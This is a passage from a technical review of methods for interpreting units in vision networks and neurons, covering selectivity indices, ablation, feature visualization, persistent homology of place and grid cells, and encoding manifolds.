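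Training then changed the face units, and the effect depended on the images. Networks trained on ImageNet with added faces had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks, but the remaining units were more selective. Training on a version of ImageNet with few faces reduced both the number of face units and their selectivity. Training on the original ImageNet, which contains faces but has no category for them, also made the units less selective. A researcher who measured only this trained network would have concluded that training produced the preference for faces, when training had weakened it.

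A random-weight baseline reveals this kind of error, but fresh random weights differ from trained ones in their overall size and distribution as well as in their arrangement. An abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) instead describes an "untrained" AlexNet made by shuffling the weights of a trained one, which keeps the same values and destroys only their arrangement.

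An untrained baseline can also show what training adds. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.7 percent of units were number-selective in untrained copies of AlexNet and 5.7 percent in trained copies. The trained units were more sharply tuned, with an average selectivity index of 0.95 instead of 0.57. Yet a simple classifier that used the activations to decide which of two pictures had more dots was right 84.5 percent of the time with the untrained network and 85.4 percent with the trained one.

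The two networks differed on a harder task, in which the classifier had to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots when the other picture contained more white dots, for example three out of four against five out of ten. The classifier scored 49.9 percent with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6 percent with the trained one. Cho and colleagues also found that, in all twelve architectures they tested, the directions of activation space that encode number and proportion were further apart after training. Training on randomly shuffled labels instead left them closer together than in an untrained network.

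The improvement did not require natural images. Training on computer-generated patterns separated number from proportion more strongly than training on photographs without labels did. Training on pure noise raised the score on conflicting pairs to 72.5 percent, but the score on pairs without a conflict was only 52.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for the ordinary trained network. Cho and colleagues cannot explain this result, and it is a reason to report both kinds of trial.

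Tests with photographs may show a larger effect of training than tests with dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks and humans* reports that groups of units in trained and untrained AlexNet represent the number of objects in real scenes differently. It suggests that training teaches the network to separate objects from their backgrounds, a skill it hardly needs for dots on a plain background.

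### Drawn, optimised and natural images

Drawn shapes may not show how strongly a unit can respond. Pospisil and colleagues found that simple shapes drove units in AlexNet's late layers over a much narrower range than photographs did. Feature visualization has the opposite problem, because it can push an activation higher than any photograph does. In both cases, the unit may be in a state it rarely or never reaches in normal use.

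*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) measured how much optimised images help people predict what a unit does. Participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were right 82 percent of the time when the references were optimised images and 92 percent when they were photographs that strongly activate the channel. With only one reference image, the figures were 65 and 73 percent.

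Optimised images are therefore useful, but the simpler method of showing photographs works better for helping people predict activations. The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the test images were also photographs. Someone who sees a bird among the references can look for a bird in the test pair without knowing which part of it matters. The experiment measures how well people predict activations, which they can do with a wrong idea of the cause. For 3b:379, photographs of clocks would have helped a participant pick out other clocks, though the unit responds to curves.

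Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualization can produce a picture unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They built small circuits into a network that distinguish natural images from the artificial images that occur during optimisation. In simplified form, the manipulated unit computes

f(x) = s(x) · A(x) + (1 − s(x)) · B(x)

where s(x) is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. On photographs the unit behaves exactly like A. But optimisation starts from an artificial image, where only B affects the activation, so it produces whatever picture B prefers. An inspector would see a picture of B's choosing while the unit did A's job.

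No such circuit had arisen by accident in training, so the construction shows only that deception is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks and found that these networks process optimised images very differently from photographs, even when both strongly activate the same final unit. They also proved that feature visualization can be relied on only for a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. The proof does not settle whether the method works for a particular trained unit, which has to be checked against photographs.

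Optimised images don't give the experimenter the control over content that Rust and Movshon cite in defence of artificial stimuli. The optimisation algorithm may add details the experimenter did not intend, such as the comb-like lines around the preferred curves of the 3b units. Drawn arcs avoid this problem, but they are also unlike the training images, and small changes to them had large effects on the curve units.

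Rust and Movshon's advice to test a finished model on natural images is easy to follow with network units. An experimenter can use the drawings to describe the unit, predict its responses to a random sample of photographs, and then measure the actual responses. The sample has to be random, or cover every level of activation, because the few photographs that activate a unit most can all fit a description that fails on the rest.

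### Units the network can do without

A unit may pass all of these tests and still contribute little to the network's output. Researchers can check this by *ablation*, which means removing the unit, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how much accuracy falls.

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the effect of ablating channels with how selective the channels were for one category. Their selectivity index is

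(μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's average activation for the category that excites it most and μrest is its average for all the others. They found little relation between the two. Ablating a highly selective unit did about as much damage to overall accuracy as ablating an unselective one.

However, overall accuracy can hide the damage. Suppose removing one unit from a classifier with a thousand equally common categories reduces the share of goldfish it recognises from 80 percent to 30. If its accuracy on the other categories doesn't change, overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the effect on each category separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But they also found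 that ablating single units significantly damaged accuracy on particular categories, and that selectivity helped predict how important a unit was to those categories.

The index is also open to question. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 categories with 100 images each, and a unit has an activation of 1 for 10 of the 100 goldfish images and for 1 percent of all other images, and 0 otherwise. Its average activation is 0.1 for goldfish and 0.01 for other images, so the index is 0.09/0.11, or 0.82, which looks highly selective. Yet 999 of the 1,009 images that activate the unit are from other categories. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet's units and found that they give divergent estimates. If the index overstates selectivity, its weak relation to ablation damage is weak evidence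 about units that are truly selective.

Redundancy complicates ablation further. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect on the network's performance, even if removing both greatly reduces it. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) removed connections instead of units. When they randomly removed over 70 percent of the weights in a top layer of AlexNet, performance fell by less than 30 percent. The same treatment of the first layer reduced performance almost to chance. A small effect from ablating one late unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the unit encodes, and ablating a whole family of units together is a better test.

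Some studies offer a different kind of evidence by training a new classifier on the activations of the tuned units and showing that it performs well. Nasr and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. Using only the number-selective units, it was right 81 percent of the time. This shows that the information is present in the units, but the original network may not use it.

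Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained networks. A classifier that used only the 465 face-selective units distinguished faces from other pictures nearly as well as one that used all 43,264 units in the layer. But the untrained networks had no task to perform, so they could not have relied on these units for anything. A classifier that used only units selective for other objects could also detect faces.

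Nasr and Nieder describe the units tuned to zero as functionally relevant to how well the network discriminates between numbers. Because this result concerns numbers, which the network had not learned to judge, it does not show that the units help the network recognise objects.

Setting an activation to zero can also do damage beyond removing the unit's information. Unit 3b:379 is already at zero in 89 percent of cases. But if a unit is usually at 5, a constant zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Cho and colleagues avoided this by removing only the variation along the directions that carry number or proportion, which left the average activation unchanged. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Any damage beyond what the control causes is more likely to come from the lost information than from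 the disturbance.

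## Recovering a stimulus space from overlapping receptive fields

A tuning curve covers only the property that the experimenter chose to vary. Recording many units together avoids this limit. When two units are active for the same image, their stimulus-space receptive fields overlap, and the experimenter can detect this from the activations without knowing what the image shows. With enough units, the list of overlaps can reveal whether the hidden stimulus space is a line, a ring or something more complicated. Researchers developed the method for cells that encode an animal's location, because they could compare the recovered space with the actual room.

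### Groups of place cells

A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. O'Keefe discovered these cells in rats around 1971. A place field is a receptive field in a stimulus space whose points are locations on the floor.

Researchers who already know the place fields can reconstruct a rat's path from the recorded firing of its cells. According to *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*, 40 to 50 fields are enough to do this in a small space. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what someone could learn about the room from the firing alone.

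Curto and Itskov divide the recording into windows of 250 milliseconds. A rat walking at 10 centimetres per second covers 2.5 centimetres in that time, much less than the width of a typical field, so cells that fire in the same window very probably have overlapping fields. A cell counts as active if its firing rate in the window is at least six times its average. The cells active in one window form a *cell group*. Because a window boundary can split a group, they repeat the division from eight different starting points, which produces a list of groups that contains no locations.

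### The nerve theorem

To turn the list into a shape, draw a point for each unit and an edge between two units that are ever active together. If three units are active together, fill in the triangle between them. Four units make a solid tetrahedron, and larger groups make its higher-dimensional analogues. This object is the *nerve* of the fields. Curto (2016), in *What can topology tell us about the neural code?*, defines it for fields U₁, …, Uₙ as

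N = { σ ⊆ {1, …, n} : ⋂ᵢ∈σ Uᵢ ≠ ∅ }

where σ is a group of units and the condition means that their fields share at least one point. The *nerve theorem* relates this object to the stimulus space X:

if U₁ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ = X and every non-empty ⋂ᵢ∈σ Uᵢ is contractible, then N ≃ X

The fields must also be open sets, which they are if each field is the region where a continuous tuning curve exceeds a threshold. A set is *contractible* if it can shrink to a point within itself without tearing. A disc is contractible, but a ring or a set in two separate pieces is not. Each field must be contractible, as well as the overlaps. The sign ≃ means that N and X have the same shape apart from bending, stretching, thickening and thinning, so they have the same number of pieces, loops and enclosed cavities.

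Convex fields satisfy the condition. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the intersection of convex sets is also convex. On a circle, arcs shorter than half the circumference also satisfy it, because two such arcs cannot overlap at both ends.

The nerve theorem requires more than each field being path-connected, meaning in one piece. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) applies nerves to simple neural networks and states the theorem correctly, but then treats covers by path-connected sets as sufficient. The three wide arcs around a circle described below are a counterexample.

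We can't infer anything about the space from the list of groups unless we assume something about the fields. *The neural ring* (2012) shows that if the fields don't have to be convex, any list can arise in a space of any dimension. Curto gives a construction on a line in which each group gets its own short, separate interval, and each unit's field consists of the intervals of all the groups it belongs to, so the fields are scattered fragments arranged to fit the list.

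The counts of pieces, loops and cavities are the *Betti numbers* β₀, β₁ and β₂. For loops,

β₁ = E − V + β₀ − T

where E is the number of edges, V the number of points and T the number of filled triangles, leaving out any triangle whose outline the others already fill. A hollow triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 1 loop. Filling it in reduces the count to zero.

Overlaps between pairs of fields are not enough in general to count the holes in a floor, although Curto and Itskov state that they are. Three fields can overlap in pairs around a hole, or they can all share a common point. The pairwise overlaps are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking whether all three fields overlap at once.

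### Simulated rats

Curto and Itskov tested the procedure on simulated rats in five square rooms, typically a metre wide, with zero to four holes in the floor. Each rat wandered for 50 minutes. In each of 300 trials per room, 70 circular fields with radii of 10 to 15 centimetres covered the floor. To add noise, the researchers moved a percentage of each cell's spikes to random times. A trial succeeded only if all five Betti numbers from β₀ to β₄ were correct, so success by chance was very unlikely.

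With little noise, nearly every trial succeeded. The success rate remained very high with 5 percent of spikes moved and stayed above half with 10 percent. The method tolerates this noise because a few stray spikes rarely bring a cell to the firing threshold of six times its average rate.

As a control, Curto and Itskov mixed cells from different rooms. Every mixed data set produced higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor cannot have, so Betti numbers can sometimes show that the activity does not come from a single space of the expected kind. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* develops formal tests of whether firing is consistent with one coherent space.

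The simulated conditions favour the method. The fields cover the whole floor, every hole is wider than a field, and the rat explores thoroughly. Curto and Itskov acknowledge that these requirements are hard to meet in a real recording.

### Eight units on a circle

The same method applies to the orientation of a curve, which runs around a circle of 360 degrees. Suppose eight units prefer 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on, and each has a field 80 degrees wide. The unit at 0 is active from −40 to 40 degrees and its neighbour from 5 to 85, so they overlap from 5 to 40. The next unit's field begins at 50 degrees, so it doesn't overlap the first unit's. Each field therefore overlaps only its two neighbours, and the nerve is a ring of eight points and eight edges, which has one loop, like the circle.

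| Fields | Points | Edges | Filled triangles | Loops | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, 80° wide | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | None |
| The same with one unit removed | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | The fields do not cover the circle |
| The same eight, one with a second field | 8 | 11 | 2 | 2 | One field is in two pieces |
| Three, 250° wide | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | The overlaps are in several pieces |

Removing the unit at 180 degrees leaves the angles from 175 to 185 uncovered, and the ring becomes a chain of seven points. The theorem still holds, but only for the 350-degree arc that the remaining fields cover, which has no loop. Gaps like those in the 3b curve family of InceptionV1 could break a ring in this way.

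With that unit restored, suppose the unit at 0 degrees has a second field, also 80 degrees wide, centred on 180 degrees. An echo in a curve detector would produce such a field if it exceeded the threshold. The unit at 0 degrees then also overlaps with the units at 135, 180 and 225 degrees, which adds three edges and two filled triangles. The formula gives 11 − 8 + 1 − 2 = 2 loops. The nerve represents 0 and 180 degrees as one place because the same unit is active at both.

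Recovery fails differently for three units with preferred angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees and fields 250 degrees wide. Each field is a single arc, but any two meet at both ends, so their overlap has two pieces, 130 and 10 degrees wide. All three fields also overlap in three short arcs around the preferred angles. The nerve depends only on whether the triple overlap exists, not on how many pieces it has, so the nerve contains the filled triangle and has no loop.

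Some real place cells also have two-part fields. Curto and Itskov put the share of such cells at 5 to 10 percent in rooms a metre wide and propose a way to detect them. Their method takes all the groups that contain a given cell and links two groups if they differ by exactly one cell. If the linked groups form two separate clusters, the method treats the cell as two cells. With this correction, the simulations still performed very well when 10 percent of cells had two fields.

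The method works only if other fields cover both parts of the divided field. In the example above, the unit at 0 degrees is the only one active at exactly 0 degrees, and at 180 degrees it is active with one other unit. These two groups differ by one unit, so the method links them and misses the split. With sixteen units of the same width, at least two others are active throughout each part, so the clusters separate.

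### Using every threshold

The width of a field depends on the threshold, so the nerve does too. *Persistent homology* avoids having to choose one threshold by computing the nerve at all of them and recording how long each loop lasts. Scoccola, Lim and Harrington (2025), in *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation*, describe how graded responses produce such a nested family of nerves. As the threshold falls, fields widen and new edges and triangles appear, but none disappear. A group σ enters at the level

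t(σ) = max over images x of [ min over i in σ of fᵢ(x) ]

which is the highest level that all its units reach together on some image. The experimenter can calculate it directly from a table of activations.

Suppose the eight units have the idealised tuning curve from the start of the report, which peaks at 1 and falls to zero 45 degrees away. At a threshold just below 1, the nerve is eight separate points. When the threshold falls to 0.74, neighbouring fields begin to overlap, so all eight edges appear at once and close the ring. The loop lasts until the threshold reaches zero, so its bar runs from 0.74 to 0 and has length 0.74. If one unit has an echo of height 0.3, a second loop appears when the threshold falls to 0.3, and its bar has length 0.3, shorter than the real loop's.

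Raising the threshold also makes the three wide fields informative. When they shrink to between 120 and 240 degrees, each pair still overlaps but no region is common to all three, so the triangle is hollow and the loop returns.

Reading long bars as real structure and short ones as noise is only a rule of thumb, since an echo as strong as 0.7 would produce a bar nearly as long as the real one. Small errors in the activations do little harm, though. Paluzo-Hidalgo reviews a stability theorem which implies that, for a construction like this one, changing each activation by at most ε moves each end of a bar by at most ε.

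### Sampling, noise and mixed tuning

The theorem concerns the fields themselves, but an experimenter sees only responses to the images in the test set. If the eight-unit family is shown arcs only at its preferred angles, exactly one unit responds to each arc, and the nerve is eight isolated points even though the fields overlap. Each overlap is 35 degrees wide, so arcs spaced evenly at less than 35 degrees will reveal them all. Uneven sampling can still miss an overlap. If no image in a collection of photographs contains a curve between 5 and 40 degrees, the nerve lacks one edge and the ring looks like a chain, just as it would if a unit were missing.

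Noise and unexpected images have the opposite effect, adding false connections. One accidental joint response from opposite units adds a loop. A picture of a full circle could be worse because it contains arcs facing every direction. If it activates all eight units together, it adds every possible edge and triangle to the nerve, and the loop disappears. An experimenter can require several images to activate a group of units together before accepting the group, but this also discards real overlaps that appear in few images.

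Units tuned to different variables cause a more serious problem. Suppose eight units encode orientation and eight others encode hue, which is also circular. In the combined stimulus space, an orientation unit's field is a band that runs all the way around in the hue direction, so it isn't contractible. Every hue unit overlaps with every neighbouring pair of orientation units, and the resulting triangles between one hue unit and these pairs fill in the orientation ring. The hue ring is filled in the same way. The nerve therefore has no unfilled loops, although each set of eight would produce one by itself.

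If each unit instead responds to a combination of one orientation and one hue, the fields are small patches and the theorem applies. But eight steps along each variable require 64 units, and adding a third variable raises the number to 512.

*Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (2015) covers the case where the experimenter already knows one or more of the variables. It fits a statistical model to remove the part of each cell's activity that the known variables explain, then looks for the shape of what remains. The result depends on how well the model captures the effect of the known variables.

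### Clique topology

A list of groups requires a decision about when a unit is active. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, start instead from the correlation between the activities of each pair of cells. For place cells, the correlation falls as the distance between their fields grows, but in a nonlinear way, and for other cells the relation may be unknown. Suppose that the measured correlations are

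Cᵢⱼ = f(Aᵢⱼ)

where A is a more meaningful measure of closeness and f is some unknown increasing function. Standard methods based on eigenvalues can mistake the effect of f for structure. The ranking of the pairs is the same in C and A, so Giusti and colleagues use only the ranking.

The method adds edges between cells one at a time, starting with the most strongly correlated pair. When every pair in a set of cells has an edge, the set is a *clique*, and the method fills it in. It then plots the number of holes in each dimension against the share of possible edges added so far. Random rankings produce many holes, with higher peaks in higher dimensions. Rankings based on distances between points produce far fewer, because two cells that are both close to a third are usually fairly close to each other, so triangles fill in early.

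Giusti and colleagues recorded 88 place cells while a rat explored an open space. The correlations between cells produced about a tenth as many holes as 1,000 shuffled versions did. This count fell within the range for the geometric controls, which used distances between random points in cubes of 5 to 88 dimensions. Eight of the nine recordings agreed with these controls.

Another control tested whether the structure in the correlations depended on the shape of the fields or arose simply because all the cells depend on the rat's position. The researchers divided each measured field into a 100 by 100 grid, shuffled the squares and simulated the firing along the rat's real path. The numbers of two- and three-dimensional holes then fell outside the geometric range, but the number of loops stayed within it, so counting loops alone would have missed the difference.

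The correlations also looked geometric in all five recordings of rats running in a wheel and in three of four recordings during REM sleep. Giusti and colleagues conclude that the hippocampal network itself, and not only the rat's location, shapes the correlations. The method can show that some space organises the cells, but not what that space represents. In noisy data, even the dimension of the space is hard to determine.

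Using only pairwise overlaps can also miss a real loop. If three units are spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle and have fields 150 degrees wide, each pair of fields overlaps, but no point lies in all three. Their nerve correctly has one loop, but the clique method fills in the triangle.

### The torus in grid cells

Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal lattice. On the floor of a room, each cell's field has many separate pieces, so the nerve theorem does not apply. Curto explains that the theorem's condition can be restored by considering one hexagonal tile of the repeating pattern, where each cell has a single field. Leaving the tile through one edge is equivalent to entering through the opposite edge, and joining opposite edges turns the tile into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The space recovered from the cells' overlapping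 fields should therefore have one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, using recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They found six modules (sets of grid cells with similar spacing and orientation), each with 66 to 189 cells. They set aside cells that were also tuned to head direction, because these should encode a larger space, which would take more cells to reveal.

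They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per cell, as with the loop traced by a rotating arc, instead of building a nerve from the cells' fields. Persistent homology can also find the shape of such a set of points. The analyst places a small ball around each point and grows all the balls together. As the balls grow, their nerve gains edges and fills in, and a loop that lasts over a wide range of radii produces a long bar. To save time, most programs use only the distances between pairs of points and fill in cliques, as Giusti and colleagues do.

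For each module, Gardner and colleagues kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, reduced them to the six directions of greatest variation and selected 1,200 representative points. In all six modules, the open-field recordings gave four long bars, one for a single piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. As a control, they shifted each cell's activity in time by a separate random amount, which preserves the cell's firing pattern but destroys its timing relative to the others. In 1,000 shuffles, no bar was as long as the real ones. However, the torus was clear only after they reduced the data to a few directions.

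The same four bars appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track, although the track distorted the hexagonal pattern. They also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One failure may have been due to the small number of cells (72). In another module, the researchers found no torus during slow-wave sleep when they analysed all 111 cells, but they found one when they analysed only the 69 that fired in bursts. Analysing a mixed population as a whole can therefore obscure a shape that is clear in one subpopulation.

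A sphere with two separate hoops attached to it has the same Betti numbers as a torus, so four long bars do not prove that the shape is a torus. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two loops to assign a pair of angles to each moment and checked how each cell's activity varied with them. Nearly all the cells had a single field on the torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's activity better than the rat's position in the room did. To avoid circularity, they left each cell out of the calculation of the angles used to predict its activity.

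A later paper, *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, and a three-dimensional torus for grid cells also tuned to head direction. The torus can therefore appear even when the animals' movement does not cover two dimensions. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) find that rhythmic activity plays a key role in whether the torus appears. The shuffled control shifts each cell separately, which also disrupts any rhythm the cells share, so it cannot separate the effect of that rhythm from the effect of the cells' spatial tuning.

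### Distances and tuning curves

Overlaps between receptive fields do not determine distances in the stimulus space, because stretching one part of the space and compressing another changes none of the overlaps. For example, the fields of four of the eight orientation units could together cover a quarter of the circle, while the other four cover the rest. If each field still overlaps only with its two neighbours, the nerve is the same ring as before.

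Curto and Itskov recover distances, but only by assuming that all fields have similar sizes. They treat each cell group as a location and link groups that differ by one cell. The length of a link depends on how many cells the two groups share, and the distance between any two groups is the length of the shortest path between them. With 90 cells, the recovered distances in the simulated room were wrong by an average of 3.6 percent of the room's width, after the researchers set the overall scale. The error grew rapidly when field sizes varied too much.

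The assumption also makes distances depend on how densely the fields cover a region. More fields mean more steps between two locations, so a densely covered region appears larger than it is. If eight curve units were tuned near one orientation and four covered the rest of the circle, this method would exaggerate differences in angle near that orientation.

Distances between the activation vectors do not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that with narrow tuning, these distances stop growing once two stimuli activate different units. In the eight-unit family, arcs at 0, 90 and 180 degrees each activate a different single unit. If every peak has a height of 1, the activation vector for 0 degrees is √2 away from the vectors for both 90 and 180 degrees, although the second angle is twice as far from 0. With wider tuning curves, the distance grows over a larger range of angles.

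The rotations that Kriegeskorte and Wei describe preserve all these distances but replace each tuning curve with a weighted mixture of the original curves. One such rotation turns the eight identical peaks into a nearly constant response and seven waves with roughly one to four cycles around the circle.

Persistent homology of the points gives the same result before and after the rotation, because it uses only distances, which the rotation preserves. The loop is still present in the population, but a nerve built from the fields of the rotated units does not contain it. The nearly constant unit is active at every angle, so it belongs to every group of overlapping units and fills in the ring.

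## Mapping whole populations of network units

In the example with orientation and hue units, mixing just two families hid both rings. A classifier layer mixes hundreds of channels tuned to different things, and nobody knows beforehand which belong together. Some researchers have looked for structure in all the learned weights of a layer. Others have recorded a layer's responses to a fixed set of moving patterns and arranged the units by how similarly they respond.

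### Shapes in the learned weights

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, studied filter weights without recording unit responses. A 3×3 filter has a separate 3×3 block of weights, or slice, for each channel in the layer below. They treated each slice as a point with nine coordinates. They subtracted the slice's average from each weight and scaled the result to a standard length, leaving only the pattern of the weights.

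They filtered the resulting cloud by density because it contains many stray points. For each point they measured the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, then kept the fraction p of points with the shortest distances. They used persistent homology to look for loops in the remaining points. They also drew the cloud with Mapper, which sorts the points into overlapping bins, groups nearby points within each bin and links any two groups that share a point.

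The approach came from work on photographs. In 2008, Carlsson and three colleagues had found that the most common patterns in small patches of natural images lie on three circles. The *primary circle* consists of edges at every angle. For a 3×3 slice, an idealised version is

w(x, y) = (x cos φ + y sin φ) / √6

where x and y are each −1, 0 or 1. As φ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the nine weights trace a perfect circle. Each of the two *secondary circles* keeps one orientation and passes from an edge to a line, then to the reversed edge and the reversed line. Both cross the primary circle twice, which divides the figure into eight arcs joined at four points. By the formula for β₁, it has 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 loops.

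Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found some of the same circles in networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and on ImageNet.

| Network | Convolutional layer | Main shape |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | Primary circle |
| Digits | 2 | Very weak primary circle |
| Small photographs, grey | 1 | Five clusters, no clear circle |
| Small photographs, grey | 2 | Primary circle |
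| Small photographs, colour | 1 | All three circles |
| Small photographs, colour | 2 | Primary circle |
| Small photographs, colour, no pooling | 1 | Primary circle and a stronger, unfamiliar one |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 2 to 12 | Primary circle |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 13 | Unfamiliar circle |

The unfamiliar circle combines edges, lines and more irregular patterns, and has no counterpart in the work on image patches. In VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16, it already dominates the fifth layer.

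In the colour networks, the primary circle appeared in the first layer after 300 training steps, broke apart at 500 and returned at 1,500 with traces of the secondary circles. It appeared in the second layer at 1,000 steps. Random initial weights alone do not explain the circle, since it was not there from the start.

The density filter strongly affects the result. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found one circle in the densest 14 percent of the colour networks' first-layer slices and three in the densest 35 percent. Across their experiments, they varied k from 10 to 200 and kept between 10 and 50 percent of the points. They also needed many slices, and most of the clouds for the small networks pool them from 48 to 100 separately trained copies. The circle therefore often describes what such networks tend to learn and may be incomplete in any one of them. For VGG16 they used a single network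 but showed only Mapper graphs, without the long bars that support the circles in the smaller networks.

To test whether the circle is useful, they fixed the first layer of a digit network to 64 evenly spaced filters from an ideal primary circle and trained the rest as usual. The network then classified photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, with 28 percent accuracy. An ordinary network reached 11 percent, and one with fixed random filters reached 12 percent. Guessing gives about 10 percent. Filters for edges at every angle are a sensible choice for reading digits anyway, so the gain doesn't show that the circular shape itself matters.

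A circle of weights also differs from a circle of tuned units, because only first-layer weights form a picture of what a unit responds to. In a later layer, a slice that looks like an edge adds an earlier channel's activations on one side and subtracts them on the other. Each unit in VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 slices, which may be scattered across the cloud. The cloud therefore shows which spatial patterns are common in the weights, but not which units resemble one another.

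### Turning responses into a map

*Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* (Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *encoding manifold* to compare neurons in mice with units in classifiers. In the table of twelve units and a thousand arcs described at the start, each row is a stimulus and each column is a unit. An encoding manifold treats each column, rather than each row, as a point, so units with similar responses lie close together.

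Dyballa and colleagues used six kinds of stimulus: gratings at a low and a high spatial frequency, and fields of dots or short dotted lines, either lighter or darker than the background. Each moved in eight directions. The patterns repeat across the whole screen, so a neuron's response depends little on where its receptive field lies.

The recordings form a *tensor*, a block of numbers with one axis for units, one for stimuli and one for direction and time together. The next step, nonnegative tensor factorisation, approximates the block as a sum of a few simple components:

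T(i, s, t) ≈ Σᵣ λᵣ aᵣ(i) bᵣ(s) cᵣ(t)

Here cᵣ is a pattern of response over directions and time, bᵣ(s) is how strongly stimulus s evokes it, aᵣ(i) is how strongly unit i shows it, and λᵣ sets the component's overall size. None of the factors may be negative. The numbers λᵣaᵣ(i) are unit i's coordinates.

Suppose each unit's position is given by its values on two components, a steady response to gratings and a brief response to dark dots. Units at (3, 0) and (2.8, 0.2) both respond mainly to gratings and are 0.28 apart. A unit at (0, 3) responds only to dots and is 4.24 away from the unit at (3, 0).

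An algorithm then links each unit to similar ones, choosing the neighbourhood size separately in each part of the space. This produces a weighted graph of which units respond similarly, which need not match how the units are connected in the network. Finally, *diffusion maps* turns the graph into coordinates for plotting, using random walks that move from unit to unit and follow strong links more often. Two units are plotted close together if walks starting from each soon reach the same units.

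To check the procedure, Dyballa and colleagues simulated neurons tuned to different orientations, in a model whose stable states form a ring. The procedure recovered the ring from the neurons' responses alone.

For the real cortex, however, they removed each neuron's preferred direction by letting the factorisation shift its responses around the eight directions. Two neurons that differ only in preferred direction then land in the same place. This helps to reveal other differences but hides the variable most central to this report. Applying the same step to a family of curve units that were rotated copies of one another would shrink the family to roughly a single point. Dyballa and colleagues did recover a ring-like arrangement in the visual cortex, but only after selecting the orientation-tuned neurons that responded mainly to low-frequency gratings, which made up about 35 percent of the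 population.

### Clusters in the retina and in classifiers

The map of 1,149 cells from mouse retinas had distinct clusters. To check whether these were real cell types, Dyballa and colleagues measured the cells' spatial receptive fields separately, by averaging checkerboard noise. Within a cluster, the fields covered the retina like tiles, which is typical of a single cell type. The map of 640 neurons from the primary visual cortex had no distinct clusters, and response properties changed gradually from one neighbourhood to the next.

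The classifiers differed greatly from the cortex, and Dyballa and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are "more like big retinas than little brains". They sampled 2,000 units from a stage of ResNet-50, favouring the more active ones, and found clusters even more distinct than the retina's. Most clusters contained units from a single channel. VGG16 gave a similar result. MouseNet and a version of AlexNet trained without labels, both of which others had proposed as models of the mouse visual system, also had dense groups, typically from one channel, separated by sparse regions. A clustering algorithm supported the comparison between retina, cortex and classifiers.

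Many individual ResNet-50 units had response profiles much like those of cortical neurons, so tuning curves of single units would not have shown the difference between the two populations.

The time axis means less in a classifier than in a brain. ResNet-50 processes each frame separately, so its "response over time" to a drifting grating is its response to a series of still gratings with different phases. Mouse neurons can also differ in how quickly they respond or how long they keep firing, which may help spread the cortical neurons out.

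### A model of mouse vision

Two later papers apply the method to a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex from video, rather than classifying images. Wang and colleagues published the network in 2025 as a *foundation model*, meaning a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt. It has convolutional layers, followed by a recurrent module that carries information from frame to frame and a readout fitted to each mouse. *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025) and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) both map the network one layer at a time.

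In the current procedure, described in the 2026 paper, Bertram and colleagues choose 40 channels in a layer and 50 units from each, again favouring active ones. They present 11 stimulus types in eight directions for 37 frames, then keep the spatial frequency that gives the stronger response, which leaves six stimuli. The resulting tensor is 2,000 units × 6 stimuli × 296 direction-frame combinations (8 × 37). They run the factorisation 50 times from different starting points and use the result with the smallest error. The factorisation needs 8 to 17 components, depending on the layer. The error is 37 percent in the first layer and 9 percent at the output, so the map of the first layer leaves out much more of the units' responses.

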